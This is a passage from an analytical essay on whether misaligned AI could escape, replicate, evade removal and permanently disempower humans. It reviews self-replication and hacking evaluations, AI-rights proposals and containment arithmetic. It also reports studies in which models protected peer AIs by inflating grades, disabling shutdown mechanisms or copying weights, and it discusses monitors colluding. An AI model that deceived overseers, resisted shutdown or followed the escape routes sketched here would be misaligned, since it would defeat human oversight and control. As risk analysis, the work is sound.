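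*RepliBench* (2025), from AISI, is the most direct measurement of the next steps. Sid Black and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out, getting them running on new computers, and keeping them running for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

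Five models tested by Black and colleagues could rent servers and copy weights from poorly protected machines, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five was a credible threat, although the remaining gaps in the models' abilities might close soon. By the end of 2025, two models had succeeded at more than 60% of AISI's self-replication tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work.

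An AI is less likely to complete a series of tasks than any one of them. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, its chance of completing all four would be only 13%. If it could try each step up to three times, that chance would rise to 77%. Its prospects therefore depend heavily on whether a failed attempt exposes it. A bank that rejects a false identity only delays the AI unless the bank also reports the attempt, which might stop the AI altogether.

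### Breaking into a hardened network

Hacking could help an AI at nearly every stage, including breaking out, stealing computers and money, and hiding. It is also the ability that researchers have measured best.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest test so far. Zero Energy is a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

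| Model | Successful runs, out of those that finished | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the network and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

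Progress has also been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Some of the conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking.
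- Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack.
- One of Windows's built-in protections was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in a router's settings gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services. It's hard to know whether this made the models' task easier or harder. Careless employees and forgotten old machines would probably have helped them, but more modern security tools might have stopped them. AISI notes that bigger budgets, better software around the models or a human adviser could also have improved their results.

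The lack of defenders matters most here, because an escaped AI must stay in a system after breaking in, and 15 hours is long enough for a competent security team to notice an intruder. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that countermeasures designed for AI attackers reduced the attackers' success by more than 95% in tests by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Booz Allen sells cyber-defence products, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

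Countermeasures that cut an AI's rate of successful break-ins by 95% might not be enough if it can afford to keep trying. Suppose the AI could break into every network without the countermeasures, but only one in 20 with them. If it attacked 1,000 networks at $168 each, it would spend $168,000 and still get into about 50. Defenders would do much better if they shared information quickly, because what one company learned from a failed attack could protect others.

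Tests on real products show clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, measured whether the model could find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rates as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". An AI might be able to break into many ordinary companies long before it could break into the best-protected systems.

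### Avoiding removal

Carlsmith allowed that people might fail to correct some AI attempts to gain power that fell short of world takeover. In his reply to Aschenbrenner's review for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that an AI that copied itself onto the internet and began secretly making money and improving its abilities "may well not get corrected". It might instead become one of the world's many ongoing problems, like organised crime.

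Some evidence supports his view that an intrusion can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a case from January, and staff found it only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. But these models believed they were in a simulation and ran on Anthropic's account, so the company had complete records to search. A bank or university with an unknown AI on its servers wouldn't have such records.

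A large AI is harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus. Some viruses have survived for more than ten years on old machines that nobody updates. A model with a terabyte of weights would need the memory of about 60 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, and passing data between them over the internet would make it run very slowly. In practice it would need data-centre servers, which are expensive and whose owners check the bills. It could leave copies of its weights in cheap storage as a backup, but these would do nothing until someone or something ran them.

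Amodei (2026) makes the most alarming prominent claim about this stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he considered a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

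Amodei wrote only about what such agents could do, though people sometimes repeat this as a prediction that AI will take over the internet by September 2027. For that to happen, the agents would also have to be misaligned and escape. The Zero Energy result makes his worry more credible than it was in September, because it shows that a model can work out its own way into a fairly well-protected network. It doesn't show that a model could do this across millions of different systems while their owners tried to remove it.

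Even if Amodei is right, $300 billion of damage would be less than a third of what premise 4 requires. Controlling the internet also wouldn't give the agents everything they needed, because most computers on it are laptops, phones and household devices. These are useful for attacking people and hiding from them, but not for running or training large models.

### Multiplying and improving

To grow, an AI would have to make copies faster than people removed them, and the same mathematics applies as to an epidemic. Suppose each copy sets up an average of *R* new copies before someone removes it. If *R* is 0.9, an outbreak of 100 copies will produce about 1,000 altogether and then die out. If *R* is 1.1, the same outbreak will grow to about 11,700 running copies after 50 generations. People could therefore stop the spread without finding every copy at once. A modest improvement in security could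 bring *R* below 1, although the AI would also be trying to raise *R* and might need only a small increase.

Each copy would also have to cover its costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, so a copy that worked around the clock at that rate would need roughly $96,000 a year. A skilled programmer earns several times as much per hour, and an AI that did similar work might make a good profit if it could find customers and get paid. It couldn't rent itself from OpenAI, so it would need its own servers, which might cost far more than $11 an hour but could run many copies at once. If it stole access to servers, it wouldn't have to pay for them.

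However, legitimate AI systems would compete for the same work. If anyone could hire an equally good model for $11 an hour, customers would have little reason to pay an anonymous seller more. An escaped AI might earn a lot in its first months and then struggle as prices fell, unless it was better than the models ordinary companies offered.

Making a better model is much harder than making another copy. AI does a growing share of the research inside the leading companies, but it relies on their chips, data and staff. An AI on a few hundred stolen servers would have none of these. It could still improve the software around its model or find ways to run on less hardware, which Carlsmith thinks would matter. Unless these improvements were very large, the companies it had escaped from would keep getting stronger AI while it stayed about the same. In that case, the people trying to remove it would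 gain an advantage over time, provided they could trust their newer models.

### Physical systems and people

An AI that can do terrible damage may still be unable to hold power permanently. Killing people or shutting down their infrastructure may be much easier than replacing them. If an AI lost 5% of its servers each year and couldn't replace any, it would still have about half of them after 14 years, but without people to run the power stations, it would probably lose its electricity long before that. An AI that planned ahead would have to keep people working for it, or wait until robots could do all of their work.

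There is hardly any direct evidence on whether an uncontained AI could sustain itself and grow. Administrative control of a company's research computers, the goal in Zero Energy, falls far short of control of its laboratories. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* grades persuasion as "weakly plausible", based on a few studies in narrow settings. The paper leaves out cases where people voluntarily hand decisions to AI, which may be the easiest way for an AI to reach this stage.

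Carlsmith points out that an AI could convince a company, or just a group of people, to do its bidding, so it might not need to seize a factory. Criminals and spies recruit people too, and police forces and intelligence agencies know how to look for them, so the problem would at least be familiar. But an AI could talk to millions of people at once and would need only a few to agree.

### Why METR thought the risk was low in July

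Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

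Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) doesn't put much weight on stopping a badly misaligned model. It argues that such misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but that if it had, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

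METR's judgement is reassuring about July, but it will soon be out of date. Safeguards can keep working for a while as models improve, whereas a limit on capabilities disappears when someone builds a more capable model. METR's second review of Anthropic's models dealt with AI that automates research, and METR had much more access for it. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

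The two reviews also bear more on premise 4 than on premise 5. If misaligned systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, nobody could still say that AI was too weak to be dangerous. The remaining question would be whether those systems could survive a worldwide effort to remove them, probably by taking away the computers they run on.

### Whether people could cut off the computing power

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner argued that people could stop a misaligned AI fairly easily because AI depends heavily on computing power, or *compute*. He thought that whoever has the most compute will be the most powerful, and that compute is unusually easy to control physically. If an AI started to take over the world, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy the data centres it was using. The AI would need most, or at least a large share, of the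 world's compute to win, and he asked why anyone would let it have that.

Carlsmith agreed that compute is worth watching, but he doubted that an AI would need so much. Most of the compute goes into training, and an AI that already exists only has to run. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token (a word or part of a word) as running a model of the same size. As a rough example, suppose a developer trained a model on 20 trillion tokens. The same compute would let the model process about 60 trillion tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The compute from one training run would therefore be enough for about 820,000 attacks of that length, and a thousandth of it would be enough for about 820.

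The ratio also helps the defenders. If an AI had a thousandth of the world's compute, people with the rest could run 999 copies of an equally good model for each copy the AI ran. Carlsmith replies that their compute would be less useful if they couldn't build aligned systems as good as the misaligned ones. He also thinks some of the most dangerous projects, such as making biological weapons, wouldn't necessarily take much compute, though they would require access to laboratories or other infrastructure.

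His other doubts are about whether people would use force at all. They might not know which data centres to target, because the AI could have hacked or bought computers in many places, or be working inside a company or government that was protecting it. They might not be sure anything was wrong. Some people with the power to act might disagree about the danger, or think the downsides of intervening were too great. For example, a country that bombed a data centre on a rival's territory would risk war. There might also be too many dangerous projects to stop them all.

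Some of these doubts are weaker after AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage, because almost everyone would then accept that AI could be dangerous. But people might still need convincing that a particular data centre was part of the problem, especially if they owned it and it earned them a lot of money.

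## Whether competing AI systems would hold each other in check

People wouldn't have to fight a misaligned AI alone. Other AI systems would be running at the same time, some of them nearly as capable, and their owners would have good reasons to help stop it. Aschenbrenner's point about computing power is part of this wider argument.

### Aschenbrenner's case

In his 2021 review for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner described human society as a collection of badly behaved people, groups and nations that keep each other in check. He gave the example of China, which many people consider very misaligned and which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He was quite worried about China, but he thought that competition and correction are usually very good at restraining agents like it. Amazon also has a great deal of power and doesn't share all of society's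 goals, yet society still steers it more or less towards what people want.

He expected a rogue AI to meet the same kind of resistance. He thought long-range strategic planning would be harder to build than human-level language models, so many other capable AI systems would already exist by the time an APS system misbehaved. If the system tried to hack into infrastructure or weapons, it would face specialised cyber-defence AI. If it spread disinformation, people could tell another AI to counter it. It would also need to control all the world's militaries, since one large opposing army might stop it. He found it particularly implausible that rival countries would all put the same AI, or very similar ones, in charge of their armies.

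Aschenbrenner thought only two things could defeat all this. One was a sudden take-off, in which somebody builds an advanced APS system in a world that otherwise looks like today's. The other was long, correlated deception. Many different systems would have to behave well through years of testing and use, while people gave them more and more control, and then turn on people without any of them having exposed the others.

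China and Amazon are good evidence that a powerful agent with bad goals doesn't automatically take over. But people have power on both sides of these contests. Amazon needs workers and customers, and a government can fine it or arrest its managers. If AI systems did the work, the buying and the policing, they might still restrain each other, but not necessarily for people's benefit.

### Rivals that leave humans out

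In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith first asks us to imagine a world dominated by very powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are about equally strong, so none can defeat the rest. If humans can no longer compete with any of them, the future will still be about clicks, even though the systems hold each other in check.

The argument therefore needs another step, from a world with many advanced AI systems to one in which humans and the tools they control remain competitive. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could happen:

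- In case A, people can build aligned APS systems, which allow them to keep up with the misaligned ones.
- In case B, people can't build such systems, but they have enough other advantages to keep up anyway, such as AI tools that don't plan, good computer security, control of computing power, and existing armies.

He thinks case A would be great, but it requires an alignment method that stays competitive as AI improves. He considers case B mostly a temporary fix, if it works at all, because misaligned systems would keep getting more capable. He suspected that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much case B achieves.

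Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed about several of the advantages in case B. Aschenbrenner thought narrow AI would give people ample firepower. Carlsmith expected APS systems to be better at science, strategy and persuasion, because they can make sophisticated plans and understand their situation. He admitted that this wasn't certain, and said it would be very comforting if it were false. He agreed that AI that reliably prevented hacking would help a lot, but said that attackers might have the advantage and that hacking isn't the only way to gain power.

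Aschenbrenner also thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, even if alignment in general was hard. Carlsmith didn't see why. If the defending AI is misaligned too, people must control its opportunities and incentives closely enough that it fights for them and not for itself, which is much of the problem they had failed to solve. They would also want it to win, so they would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. If a government gives a misaligned defence AI 10,000 drones to defeat a rogue AI that has 8,000, and the defence AI wins, the government will then have to get the drones back from it.

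A temporary fix might still be enough if it lasted until people reached case A. If each year brought a 20% chance of finding a competitive alignment method and a separate 10% chance that people's other advantages ran out, the method would come first about two times in three. But misaligned systems might act before then. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that once humans have an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned systems will never get another chance at power. They would therefore have the strongest reason to act together just as people were about to succeed.

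### What the systems would have to have in common

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different AI systems would fail in such a correlated way that they stopped competing with each other. Carlsmith replied that this objection conflated three kinds of correlation.

| Kind of correlation | What it requires | Does Carlsmith's argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated misalignment: systems from many developers seek power in unintended ways | A shared cause, such as nobody knowing how to build aligned systems that can compete | Yes |
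| Correlated deception: many systems hide what they would do with more power | Each system understands what people are looking for and plans far enough ahead; they needn't be in contact | Probably not, though Carlsmith expects a lot of it |
| Active collaboration: systems work together against people | A way to communicate or to predict each other, and either shared goals or a deal they all expect to benefit from | No, though he thinks it is possible |

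A shared cause of misalignment makes it much more likely that all the systems are misaligned. Suppose ten leading developers each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned system. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten systems are misaligned is about 0.1%. If the outcomes depend entirely on whether anyone has discovered a good alignment method, and the discovery spreads to every developer, the probability is 50%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

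Carlsmith wasn't sure that disempowerment requires much deception. People might knowingly use systems they had reason to distrust, as in his example of the superintelligent chimps. But if AIs neither deceived people nor collaborated with each other, it is harder to see why people wouldn't get plenty of warning. Aschenbrenner expected many chances for one AI to expose another. Carlsmith agreed that AIs that truthfully informed on others would help and that people should try to reward them, but he saw this as another temporary fix.

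If Anyone Builds It is more dismissive. It compares the idea to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The comparison is fair for superintelligence, but it assumes an enormous gap in ability, so it tells us less about systems that are only somewhat more capable than people with good tools, where case B is most plausible.

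In later work, Carlsmith writes that even copies of one model might not cooperate, because each might want power for itself. But systems might also collude without exchanging messages. An AI that is supposed to monitor another could approve behaviour it recognises as power-seeking if it correctly predicts what the other will do in return. He also notes that some monitoring, such as looking for hidden flaws in code, doesn't need an AI with long-term goals, so people could use simpler systems that would have less reason to join a plot.

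### Peace through trade and legal rights

In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith expected humans to bargain in complicated ways with misaligned AI systems that weren't yet extremely powerful, rather than face a single group of AIs united against humanity, and he took some comfort from this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose laws to encourage such bargaining. They argue that AI systems at or above human level should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can.

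They think present law makes conflict more likely. An AI belongs to its developer, who will want to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, so the system has a reason to resist. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects to lose everything. A promise never to switch it off isn't believable, because people could gain by breaking the promise later.

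Contracts change this because each one benefits both sides. A company might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for a cancer drug. If deals like this continue for long enough, they will be worth more to both sides than a war that would end them. Peace still isn't guaranteed, since each side would attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

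The proposal assumes that people will have something to sell, and *comparative advantage* explains how they might. Suppose an AI can maintain its servers in an hour, while a person takes ten hours, but the AI could use that hour of computing to do research worth $1,000. It would gain by paying the person any wage less than $100 an hour, even though it is better at both jobs. Salib and Goldstein concede that this depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but if the scarce resource were energy, which people need, the AI would do better to take it and let them starve. Even when trade is worthwhile, people's pay might not cover the cost of food and of the land that AI systems also want.

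The terms of peace also depend on who would win a war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, it could expect about 90% from fighting, so peace would leave humans with less than 10%. If people expected this shift while the odds were still even, they would have a reason to fight early.

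Salib and Goldstein recognize that shifts in power could ruin the arrangement. They would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. They also suggest that people keep some ability to inflict losses in a war, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

They argue that rights, where they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This depends on their assumption that an AI strong enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly attack if it had no rights. If it had a 95% chance of attacking and would win half the time, humans would lose in about 48% of cases. If rights reduced the chance of an attack to 20% but let the AI gain enough resources to be sure of winning, humans would lose in 20% of cases. But if the AI had only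 a 20% chance of attacking without rights, humans would lose in 10% of cases, and the same rights would double the risk. Carlsmith stresses in newer work that it isn't obvious that an AI this strong would prefer to attack.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that AI systems could agree on rules among themselves and leave humans out. They might also merge or build a joint successor that represents all their goals. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that merging would be this simple. An AI's values may not exist as a formula that others can read and combine, and it might deceive the others about which code it is running. If AI systems can't verify each other's promises, they will have more use for courts and contracts, but they would still need a reason to let humans use the same courts.

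Peace wouldn't determine who ends up with power. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with violent conflict, but even without it, people could gradually lose their influence through lawful trades.

### How AI agents treat each other now

Current models sometimes protect other AI systems without anyone asking them to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models on tasks where following instructions would lead to another AI's shutdown or deletion. In one task, a model had to grade a second AI's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the second AI's weights. The model could also read a record of how well the two had worked together.

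All eight models acted to protect the other AI, for example by inflating its grades, turning off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. They did this more often for AIs that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but sometimes did it for uncooperative ones too. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting peers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) also describes models that cheated on grading only when they thought nobody was watching.

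*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the models. They again favoured cooperative peers, but the strength of this preference did not replicate. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. In a new test, a bad grade would get a human employee fired instead of getting an AI shut down. The four models tested this way protected people about as much as they protected AIs.

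This makes loyalty to other AIs an unlikely explanation. The models may just be reluctant to harm a colleague. The systems they protected had also done poor work rather than plotted against people, and a model that covers for an incompetent colleague might still report a dangerous one. Still, the results weaken the hope that AI systems will monitor each other honestly by default, because they suggest that a monitor might protect another AI even without sharing its goals.

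*Colosseum* (2026) describes tests in which groups of agents worked on a joint task. When the researchers gave some agents a secret channel, most of the models tended to collude at the expense of the group. However, agents often planned in their messages to collude and then didn't. Measuring collusion from the messages alone would therefore exaggerate the problem.

The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026 shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate without permission, outside such experiments. But those agents all belonged to one company and had similar tasks. It would be much more worrying if AI systems from rival companies, with conflicting long-term goals, kept to a deal against the people they worked for.

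### Telling case A from case B

People couldn't tell from years of peace which case they were in. An AI that defends a company's network well might be aligned, or it might be misaligned but unable to gain anything by misbehaving. To find out, researchers would have to see what happens as people's other advantages shrink. They could run contests in a closed environment between AI built with the best safety methods and equally expensive AI built without them, and gradually take away the safer side's extra computing power and human supervision. If the safer side kept winning as both sides became more capable, that would support case A. If it won only with ten times the computing power, people would be relying on case B.

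The contests would measure how much of a competitive disadvantage safety is, but not whether the safer AI could be trusted with real power. To test that, researchers would also need to offer it what looked like a chance to collude without being caught, and find ways to check its objectives that don't depend on its behaviour. Making such an offer convincing would be hard. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

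After rogue AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, investigators could also look at how people had contained them. If people had done so by cutting off electricity and isolating networks, that would point to case B. It would be more encouraging if other developers' AI systems had fought the rogue ones despite having the chance to join them, and had then given back the extra computers and authority received for the fight. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because a misaligned AI might also help defeat a rival and wait for a better opportunity.

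## Whether containment would last and lost power could be recovered

Premise 5 would be false if people lost power but later regained it. Thorstad doubted that the loss would be permanent and gave the premise a probability of only 0.5%. Containment would also have to last, because people who stop a misaligned AI from taking over this year still have to stop it next year.

### What would make the loss permanent

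*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Someone arguing for permanence has to explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay blocked. Showing that AI could cause an enormous disaster, or that people hadn't recovered from one by some date, isn't enough. This makes premise 5 hard to forecast, because an observer in 2070 could see that humans had lost power but might not be able to tell whether they would regain it in 2100.

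If humans had a 1% chance of regaining power each year, they would more likely than not succeed within 70 years, and they would have about a 99% chance of succeeding within 500. AI systems could therefore rule for a very long time without making premise 5 true. To make the loss permanent, they would have to bring the yearly chance of recovery close to zero and keep it there.

If AI systems killed everyone, human disempowerment would immediately be permanent. If people survived, they might still be unable to remove every copy of the systems. Destroying 99.9% of a million copies would leave a thousand, and any of these might be able to make more.

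Control of weapons and production would be a stronger barrier. AI systems could use weapons to punish a rebellion, and use chip factories, power stations and robots to replace whatever the rebels destroyed. Production may matter more over centuries, since weapons and computers wear out.

If institutions no longer needed people, strikes and desertion could no longer force change, so people would lose another way to regain power. This loss of leverage could come from gradual disempowerment, or from automation by AI systems that had seized power by force.

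*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make a political order last far longer than any in history. *Lock-in* means a state of the world that keeps itself in place for a very long time. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors have different ideas. But computers can store a detailed description of a goal in many places and correct copying errors, and AI systems could keep pursuing that goal without ageing. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it had enough economic and military power to defend itself.

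*AGI and Lock-in* discusses what would be technically possible, not what is likely. It also starts with an institution that is already dominant, so it gives little evidence about whether misaligned AI systems would win in the first place. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's own series on the importance of this century, and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion linked to informal notes by Riedel, and *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough.

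### How people might regain power

The most drastic option is what Carlsmith calls a technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. This would stop almost any AI that didn't control its own factories, but it would also stop hospitals, payments and food deliveries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation might keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet have no other way to provide essential services.

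A reset would also have to last. Once people had rebuilt their computers, somebody could run an old copy of the AI from a disk or build a new one from published research.

Even when an AI does not fight back, people find it hard to give up a useful technology. In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI becomes harder to roll back as more of the economy uses it. They say labour unrest has usually only delayed automation, and they know of no good historical example of it leading to a permanent ban. The closest example they give is New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own petrol.

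People would have more bargaining power if AI systems still relied on them to repair power lines, mine copper or build chips, because workers could refuse to work until the systems returned some control. But if people relied on the same systems for food and medicine, a strike would hurt both sides, and the result would depend on which side could hold out longer.

The AI systems would have a strong reason to automate these jobs, so the chance of recovery might be highest soon after a takeover and then fall. If it started at 5% a year and fell by a fifth each year, the total chance of recovery would be only about 22%, however long people kept trying. The earlier argument that small chances add up would then fail.

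Conflict among the AI systems could give people new opportunities to regain power. Many colonies became independent after the Second World War weakened the empires that ruled them. But those empires had also relied on the colonies' soldiers and workers. If AI systems needed nothing from people, they could overthrow each other for thousands of years without any of them giving power back to humans.

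Humans could therefore lose power permanently even if no particular AI or set of goals stayed in charge. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that one institution could last for millions of years, but it depends on humans having fallen so far behind that no AI would gain by siding with them.

### Sharing power with a misaligned AI

People might also end up sharing power with a misaligned AI because removing it would do too much harm. The two sides might reach a compromise, or people might confine the AI to one part of the world or the economy. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would keep seeking more power and getting opportunities to gain it.

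These are good reasons to expect further attempts, but they don't show that the attempts would succeed. People would also have reasons to reduce the AI's share, and their own technology would keep improving. A better way to judge stability is to compare how fast the AI's holdings grow with how fast people can take them away.

Suppose misaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources and increase them by 30% a year, while everyone else's resources grow by 20% a year and neither group takes anything from the other. The ratio of the systems' resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.3/1.2, or about 1.083, each year. The systems therefore reach half of all resources after ln(99)/ln(1.3/1.2) years, which is about 57.

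Now suppose people seize or destroy part of the systems' holdings at the end of each year. The systems' share shrinks if people remove more than about 7.7% of the holdings (1 − 1.2/1.3). The table shows the effect of different removal rates.

| Holdings removed each year | What happens to the systems' share |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches half in about 57 years |
| 5% | Reaches half in about 160 years |
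| 7.7% | Stays at about 1% |
| 10% | Falls by half about every 27 years |

To contain the systems in this example, people have to remove more than 7.7% of what the systems own every year, but they don't have to find all of it. If they stop, the systems' share starts to grow again. The systems would try to change these rates. If they raised their growth rate to 40%, people would have to remove more than 14% a year.

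The growth rates are the weakest part of the illustration. In 57 years at 20% a year, everyone else's resources would grow more than 30,000-fold. Growth that large would probably run into physical limits on Earth. If all growth stopped after 30 years, the systems would have only about 10% of resources, even if nobody had removed anything. Whether they could then take the rest would depend on weapons and allies.

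Military deterrence might protect a compromise for a while, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could deter AI vastly more powerful than themselves. Aligned AI systems, if there were any, could also bargain on humans' behalf. To illustrate their simple model of this with an invented figure, suppose each superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If only one exists, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If many exist, about half are aligned, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, humans can expect to survive with about half of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 50% chance of keeping all the resources and a 50% chance of not surviving.

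Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why this could be too optimistic. Aligned and misaligned systems might fight, it might be easy for the misaligned ones to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, and an alignment tax might weaken the aligned ones' bargaining position. Over time, if the tax made aligned systems grow even slightly more slowly, humans could start with half of all resources and end up with almost none.

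### Whether containment must succeed indefinitely

People might choose to contain misaligned AI by watching it closely and disabling it whenever it became dangerous. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calls this *oversight*. It is the last of four ways in which they think humanity might survive:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
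2. People ban research that would make it that powerful.
3. Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If each of these had a 50% chance of working after the previous ones had failed, the chance of all four failing would be 6.25%. Someone who has reached premise 5 has already accepted that powerful misaligned systems exist, so they would have to rely more on oversight, or on a ban imposed before anyone built something stronger.

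Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that oversight of AI would last a few thousand years. Every method relies on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Even if AI helps people improve their defences, safety research will sometimes lag behind new capabilities. And if people do make their systems safe, developers will be tempted to build more powerful ones that may not be safe.

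Carlsmith makes a similar point with an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone if it escaped. A laboratory that stored it would need to meet far higher safety standards than bridges or almost anything else. He finds the safety records of high-security biological laboratories, nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons sites far from reassuring.

The longer containment has to last, the lower the yearly risk of losing control must be. If people had a constant 1% chance of losing control each year, the chance that they would lose it within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be about 5% over 50 years and about 95% over 3,000 years. To keep the total risk over 3,000 years below 5%, the yearly risk would have to be less than about one in 58,000.

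But there is no good reason to expect the risk to stay constant. These invented cases show how much the total depends on changes in the risk.

| Yearly risk of losing control | Total over 50 years | Total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| Always 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years | 35% | Nearly 100% |
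| An even chance that it is always 2% or always zero | 32% | 50% |

People could reduce the risk by learning from each failure, fixing security flaws and getting better at alignment. If they did this fast enough, as in the third case, the total would stop growing, and containment could last indefinitely even if it were never perfect. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument is therefore too pessimistic if it assumes that a long enough future must contain a disaster.

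More capable AI could instead raise the risk, possibly in bursts. Suppose a new model arrived every two years, each had a 2% chance of causing disaster before researchers understood it, and there was no danger the rest of the time. The total risk over 50 years would be about 40%, even though people would feel safe for most of that period.

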